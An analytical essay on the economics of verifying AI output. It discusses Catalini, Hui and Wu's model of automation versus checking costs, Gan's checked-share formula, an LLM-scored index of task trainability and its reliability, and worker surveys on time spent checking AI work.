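The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model the first and third forces in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate ($i=0$) to the hardest ($i=1$) and give each task two costs:

$$\text{cost to automate} = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad \text{cost to verify} = \frac{w\,t_i}{S}.$$

Here $K$ is computing power combined with the knowledge AI can draw on, $w$ is the wage, $t_i$ is the time before anyone can tell whether the output was good, and $S$ is the experience of the people who check it. A compiler reports some errors in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. The formula counts the whole wait, not just the minutes of inspection, because the person who approved the output is responsible for it until the result is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can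 often foresee the result.

Companies use AI for a task if automating it costs less than the wage. They can afford to check the output if checking costs less than $B$, the most they are willing to pay for it. This second condition holds when the wait $t_i$ is less than $BS/w$, so doubling either the budget $B$ or the checkers' experience $S$ doubles the longest wait the budget can cover.

These two tests divide work into four zones. The table shows 100 hypothetical tasks as AI improves and the cost of checking stays the same.

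| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | At first | AI reaches 15 more tasks | AI reaches all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The verifiable share, which is the part of all tasks that falls in the safe industrial zone, starts at 35%. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It starts at 10 percentage points (60% minus 50%) and widens to 25 and then 50 points.

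The uncheckable share of the work AI does follows a different path, falling from 25 of 60 tasks (42%) to 25 of 75 (33%) and then rising to 50 of 100 (50%). The share falls in the middle stage, even though the measurability gap more than doubles, because all 15 new tasks happen to be ones that people can check. The economists acknowledge that the gap is not the same as the amount of unverified work. They use the gap to gauge risk in periods when automation expands faster than affordable checking.

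This model counts every task equally, so its shares measure the number of tasks rather than their value. The economists also expect value to shift in the same direction as in the invented market above. They expect the price of measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing, and people to pay more for what stays scarce, including somebody who will vouch for an output and pay if it is wrong. But they add that buyers may be unable to tell carefully checked work from unchecked work. Cheap, unchecked work could then drive out carefully checked work, and the price of uncheckable outputs might not stay as high as it does in the example.

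### Why the gap widens in the model

Computing power appears only in the formula for the cost of automating a task. As it grows, that cost falls towards zero, and AI can eventually automate every task. The cost of checking depends on wages, waiting times and human experience, none of which improves with computing power. The widening gap between the two costs is therefore closer to an assumption than to a finding.

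Checking can also become more expensive in the model. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating routine work leaves fewer people with the experience to check it. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice exercises, and AI starts doing half of the routine work. Time spent learning falls from 50% to 30%. In the model, experience eventually falls by the same two fifths, and each check then costs about 67% more.

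Experts' wages can also make checking more expensive. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience costs eight times as much per hour. A check that takes this expert a quarter of the time therefore costs twice as much. Developers can also train AI on the corrections experts make, which makes automation even cheaper.

The evidence for the loss of experience is so far indirect. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, cites payroll data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. His own test found no significant effect on entry-age employment, though it could not observe hiring directly. If companies have stopped training juniors, any shortage of senior checkers would appear only when those juniors would have become senior, so nobody has been able to test that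 part of the prediction.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also builds an assumption into its definition of verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes a test for it, the paper counts it as ordinary execution instead. Verification then includes only what machines cannot yet check, so it can look permanently scarce even if machines take over more and more of the checking that people used to do.

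### If checking gets cheaper too

The economists do consider AI checkers. They set the cost of a check at the human cost or the machine cost, whichever is lower, and assume that the machine cost falls as computing power grows. Every check then eventually becomes affordable, but they call this an illusion because a checker that resembles the generator will miss the same errors. Companies would believe that more of their work was safe while its real quality declined.

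They represent this danger with a penalty, $\kappa$, in a formula for how well AI systems keep doing what people want. In the long run, the degree of alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at

$$\frac{T}{T+\eta\,\kappa\,\Delta},$$

where $T$ is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, $\eta$ is how readily systems drift away from people's intentions, and $\Delta$ is the measurability gap. Without AI checkers, $\kappa$ is 1. If $T$ is 0.2, $\eta$ is 1 and the gap is 0.3, alignment settles at 0.4. Now let AI checkers cut the gap to 0.1. If the penalty is 2, alignment rises to 0.5, but if it is 5, alignment falls to about 0.29. The break-even penalty is 3, which is also the factor by which the gap shrank.

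Whether AI checkers help depends on a penalty that the economists assume is much larger than 1 but do not estimate. Experiments with AI checkers support their concern about shared mistakes, but the problem's size varied greatly by task, and some combinations of imperfect checkers worked well. A single penalty for the whole economy is therefore probably too crude. AI checkers could be worth using for programs with thorough tests but not for research proposals.

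The gap also has an upper limit, because AI cannot do more than 100% of tasks. Once AI can do them all, the gap equals the share of tasks that people cannot afford to check. It then narrows whenever a drop in the cost of checking makes another task affordable to check. The pessimistic long-run result therefore holds only if the cost of checking stays high, not just if it falls more slowly than the cost of automation.

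How far that cost can fall depends on its mix of expert work and waiting, which the formula combines by multiplying the wage by the wait. An AI checker might do much of the work of reading a long contract, which takes a lawyer many hours, but it cannot shorten the wait for a drug's long-term effects. A simulation could, but only if someone first establishes that it predicts those effects accurately. Nobody has estimated how much of the runaway risk zone consists of expert work and how much of waiting.

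*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes remedies that narrow the gap in its model. Making companies pay for harm gives them a reason to spend more on checking. Realistic practice exercises can rebuild experience, and better monitoring can reveal mistakes sooner. The economists expect companies to do too little of this on their own, because each company pays for its own checking while others benefit from the methods and safety knowledge it produces.

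Gan offers a simpler model of the share of outputs that get checked. Let $m$ be the part of checking that machines can do at any volume, $G$ the number of outputs, $k$ the human effort that each output needs, and $V$ the human effort available. When people cannot keep up,

$$\text{checked share} = m + (1-m)\frac{V}{kG}.$$

If machines check 20% of outputs and people have time to check half of the rest, 60% of outputs are checked. If the number of outputs doubles, the checked share falls to 40%, but it returns to 60% if better tools then halve the effort each check takes. If machines can do all the checking, the share stays at 100% however many outputs there are. More output therefore lowers the checked share only where checking needs scarce human judgement and does not get easier as fast as output grows.

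ICLR, an AI conference, provides a rare record of both submissions and reviews. The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but Gan found that reviews had become shorter since 2022 and that reviewers had become less confident. Counting reviews would miss these changes. The record doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI, and it covers research papers in general, not just those that AI helped to write.

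Catalini and his colleagues' model has so far drawn summaries and interviews but no formal rebuttal. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, which introduces an interview with Catalini, jokes that the paper is less simple than its title suggests but praises its clarity about the problems of using AI at scale. Because the model dates only from February 2026, the lack of published criticism is weak evidence for it. Gan's formula makes explicit that the wider argument depends on how much of the checking machines can do, though he is not writing a critique.

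### Scoring the tasks in real jobs

Neither model uses data on how hard real work is to check. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closer. It rates 17,951 tasks by how easily developers could train a language model to do them through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the scores they receive. The tasks come from O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 894 occupations. Each rating depends partly on whether anyone can verify the result.

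In the current version, the main scores come from the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash, which works through each task in three steps:

1. It decides whether the task requires a physical body. If so, the task scores zero.
2. For other tasks, it identifies the main output and what makes that output hard to verify.
3. It writes a justification and gives a score from 1 to 10 for each of eight properties.

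The first property is how people could verify the result. A task scores 1 if only rare experts could judge it and they would disagree, and 10 if a program could settle the matter. The others are whether software can simulate the setting, whether the relevant information is available in digital form, how much cases vary, how many decisions follow one another, how quickly and precisely feedback arrives, whether software can operate the necessary tools, and whether the task leaves something that others can inspect. The researchers average the eight scores and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

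$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{average score}-1}{9}\times 100.$$

About 44% of tasks score zero because they require a physical body. The other 10,045 tasks with complete scores average 52 overall. They average 5.2 out of 10 on verification, lower than on any other property except the variety of cases.

Converting these scores into an uncheckable share requires a cut-off. The share would be at least 25% of digital tasks if those scoring 3 or lower for verification count as uncheckable, at least 50% if the cut-off is 5, and at least 75% if it is 7. To choose between these cut-offs, someone would have to measure what it costs to check the outputs of tasks at each score and how often the checks fail.

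Like verifier's law, the scores describe what AI could learn to do, not which outputs people can safely accept. The job of dishwasher scores zero because it requires hands, even though anyone can see whether a plate is clean. The model is instructed to consider methods that may become available within five years, including AI judges, so a fairly high score may partly reflect a checker that doesn't exist yet.

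Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also report figures that allow a rough comparison between the uncheckable share of jobs and the uncheckable share of pay. They divided occupations at the median of their trainability index and at the median of an earlier measure of AI exposure, then added up the US jobs in each group as of October 2022. Among occupations with high exposure, those with low trainability made up about 7% of jobs and about 8% of pay. The two shares are close even though these jobs pay more on average ($123,000 a year, compared with $99,000 for occupations high on both measures). The comparison uses trainability as a stand-in for checkability, and its wage data predate ChatGPT, so it cannot show any later fall in the price of checkable work.

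### How far to trust the scores

Using a language model made it practical to score almost 18,000 tasks with the same instructions, but the estimate of which work is hard to judge therefore depends on an AI system's unverified judgement.

The researchers repeated the scoring with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. For individual tasks, the correlations between the three models' scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The models ranked tasks similarly, but GLM-5.3 gave the digital tasks an average score of about 60, compared with 52 from each of the others. This difference matters because an estimate of the uncheckable share depends on the level of the scores as well as the ranking. The agreement doesn't prove the ranking is right, since the models may make the same mistakes about a job.

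Comparing the new index with human ratings would be a better test, but the available ratings measure something else. For the earlier exposure measure, people and GPT-4 both judged whether a language model, with extra software if necessary, could at least halve the time a task takes. The table gives the correlations with the new index across occupations.

| Who rated AI exposure | All tasks | Digital tasks only |
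|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| People | 0.85 | −0.10 |

The high correlations for all tasks mostly reflect agreement that language models cannot lay floors or cut stone. Among digital tasks, where the uncheckable share is in doubt, the new index is almost uncorrelated with the human ratings. The index may still be accurate, because a task can be quick to do with AI and still be hard to train for. But the high overall correlation is weak evidence that the scores for digital tasks are accurate. People and GPT-4 sometimes disagreed sharply even on the original question. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the exposure of medical transcriptionists at 0.23 and GPT-4 rated it at 0.87.

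Results can also change when a newer model does the scoring. An earlier version of the study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose ratings of digital tasks had a correlation of 0.15 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.38 in the later version. If researchers rescored the tasks every year with the latest model, they could not easily tell whether the work had become more checkable or the new model simply rated the same work differently.

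Exposure scores may be least reliable for the jobs that matter most for estimating the uncheckable share. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports that when three leading models rated exposure using the earlier method, their ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that combine thinking with physical work. These jobs rely heavily on judgement and unwritten knowledge. The paper also notes that a list of tasks leaves out what connects them. A manager's list might include "schedule staff" and "handle complaints" but leave out noticing that the complaints come from understaffed shifts.

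Human experts could improve on this by scoring a random sample of a few hundred tasks with the same instructions. Gan did something similar for a different measure, which separates tasks that produce work from tasks that judge it. A model scored 19,265 task descriptions, and four people scored 200 of them without seeing the model's answers. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the people's average, and they predicted the average of any three people better than the fourth person's scores did. But the four people disagreed so much that Gan does not treat any single score as the correct one.

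### Hours spent checking

Another possible source of evidence is the time people spend checking and repairing AI's work. Several software companies have surveyed workers about this:

- Glean found that workers spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI missing context, checking and debugging its outputs, and rerunning prompts, while AI saved them about 11 hours through automation. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains*, the survey covered 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia.
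- Workday surveyed 3,200 employees. Quartz reports that they lost about 37% of the time AI saved to correcting, clarifying or rewriting its output, and Brightmine's *Employees waste 1.5 weeks a year 'correcting' AI output* puts the loss at one to two hours a week.
- Zapier found an average of about 4.5 hours a week among business users of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week*.

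These figures do not form a trend, because each company asked different people about a different mix of activities. Glean's total includes supplying context, which is part of producing an output, while Workday's mostly covers repairing outputs. All three companies sell workplace software and may benefit from publicity about wasted time.

Even a consistent series would be hard to interpret. Checking time could rise because AI's work had become harder to check, because people were using AI more, or because they had become more careful. It could fall because the work had improved or because people had given up checking it. An uncheckable output also doesn't necessarily take up any checking time. Someone may spend five minutes reading an AI-written business strategy and then adopt it, while a colleague spends an hour correcting a spreadsheet, so the survey would record far more checking time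 for the spreadsheet.

Official surveys could at least use consistent questions. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of American workers said they had used AI at work for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Among those who had used it in the past week, a quarter said it had saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. If the bureau asked the same people every year how long they spent checking AI's work, and for which tasks, the answers would show whether that time was increasing.

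No study has yet measured how the uncheckable share changes over time, whether by the number of outputs or by their value. The closest records, such as the ICLR reviews and the study of code review at one software company, show how much people checked but not how much of the output they could have checked.

A direct measurement would have to start from outputs instead of jobs. Each year, researchers could draw a random sample from AI companies' usage records and ask experts whether an affordable check with a known error rate was available for each output before the user relied on it. They could also reassess the first year's sample every year. Changes in its results would show the effect of new checking tools, and comparing it with newer samples would show the effect of new kinds of work. The uncheckable share by number of outputs would be fairly easy to calculate. The share by value would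 be harder, because many people pay a flat subscription or nothing, so most outputs in the sample would have no price.
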